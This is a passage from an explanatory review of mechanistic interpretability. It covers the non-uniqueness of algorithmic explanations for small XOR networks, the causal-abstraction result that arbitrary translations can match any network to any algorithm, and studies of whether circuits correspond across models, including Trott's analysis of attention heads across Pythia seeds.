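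Their main example computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, including "at least one input is true, and not both" and "the first is true and the second isn't, or the second is true and the first isn't". These two formulas always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps, so it makes sense to ask which one a network uses.

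The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and tried two strategies:

- They looked for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and found 85. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as logic gates.
- They took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons whose states match the intermediate steps, checking that changing those states had the predicted effects. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

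Larger networks had more explanations. With the first strategy, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. These counts don't carry over directly to modular addition, because XOR's four possible inputs constrain an explanation much less than a full addition table does. But they show that accuracy and successful interventions aren't always enough to single out one algorithm.

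Under causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if researchers can translate the network's internal states into the algorithm's, and if changing corresponding states has matching effects in both. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved more generally, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, that if the translation can be any reversible function, every network can be matched to every algorithm for the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network's hidden layers keep different inputs distinct.

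A pizza network illustrates why. If its internal states distinguish every unordered pair of inputs, a complicated enough translation can recover the pair from the state and calculate whatever the clock would have stored at that point. The network then appears to run the clock, even though the translation is computing the clock's values. The same problem would affect a search for the torus-to-circle map if researchers allowed arbitrary translations.

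Experiments show that this happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used the task of completing sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" with the right name. Their translations matched the proposed algorithm on 100 per cent of interventions in language models with random, untrained weights.

Allowing only linear translations avoids this result, but researchers then have to assume that the network stores information linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a simple translation and a more accurate one. In their experiments, the translation needed for a perfect match became simpler as the language models trained, which suggests that complexity is informative. Much of the work on group networks uses linear measurements, which protects it only partly, because a linear change of coordinates recovers representation matrices from coset neurons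 too.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies to the problem of multiple explanations. One is that an explanation needn't be unique as long as it is useful for predicting or controlling a network. That may be enough for an engineer, but it doesn't help to decide whether two networks run the same algorithm. Another is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in their experiments this still left more than one candidate. They also suggest stricter standards, such as accounting for all of the network's states and justifying whatever an explanation leaves out. Wu and colleagues' accuracy proofs are a step in this direction, because anything the explanation leaves unspecified weakens the guarantee.

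### How researchers now state the hypothesis

Universality has become a broader claim since Olah and colleagues proposed it in 2020. Barez and colleagues list it among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability and discuss it alongside the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which predicts that larger models trained on more data will have more similar representations. They also list the instability of dictionary features across random seeds as a known failure, and transfer beyond transformers as an open problem.

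*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways in which two models' circuits can correspond: what they do, where they are, when they develop during training, how they connect to other components, and which region of weight space they occupy. Circuits can correspond in some of these ways but not others. For example, the $S_5$ networks of Chughtai and colleagues all performed the same function but learned their irreps in different orders.

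Trott tested two of these correspondences on attention heads that look at the preceding word or word fragment. He compared nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied more. Larger models developed them earlier and more strongly. Trott measured where the heads attend, and showing that they also play the same role in each model would require interventions.
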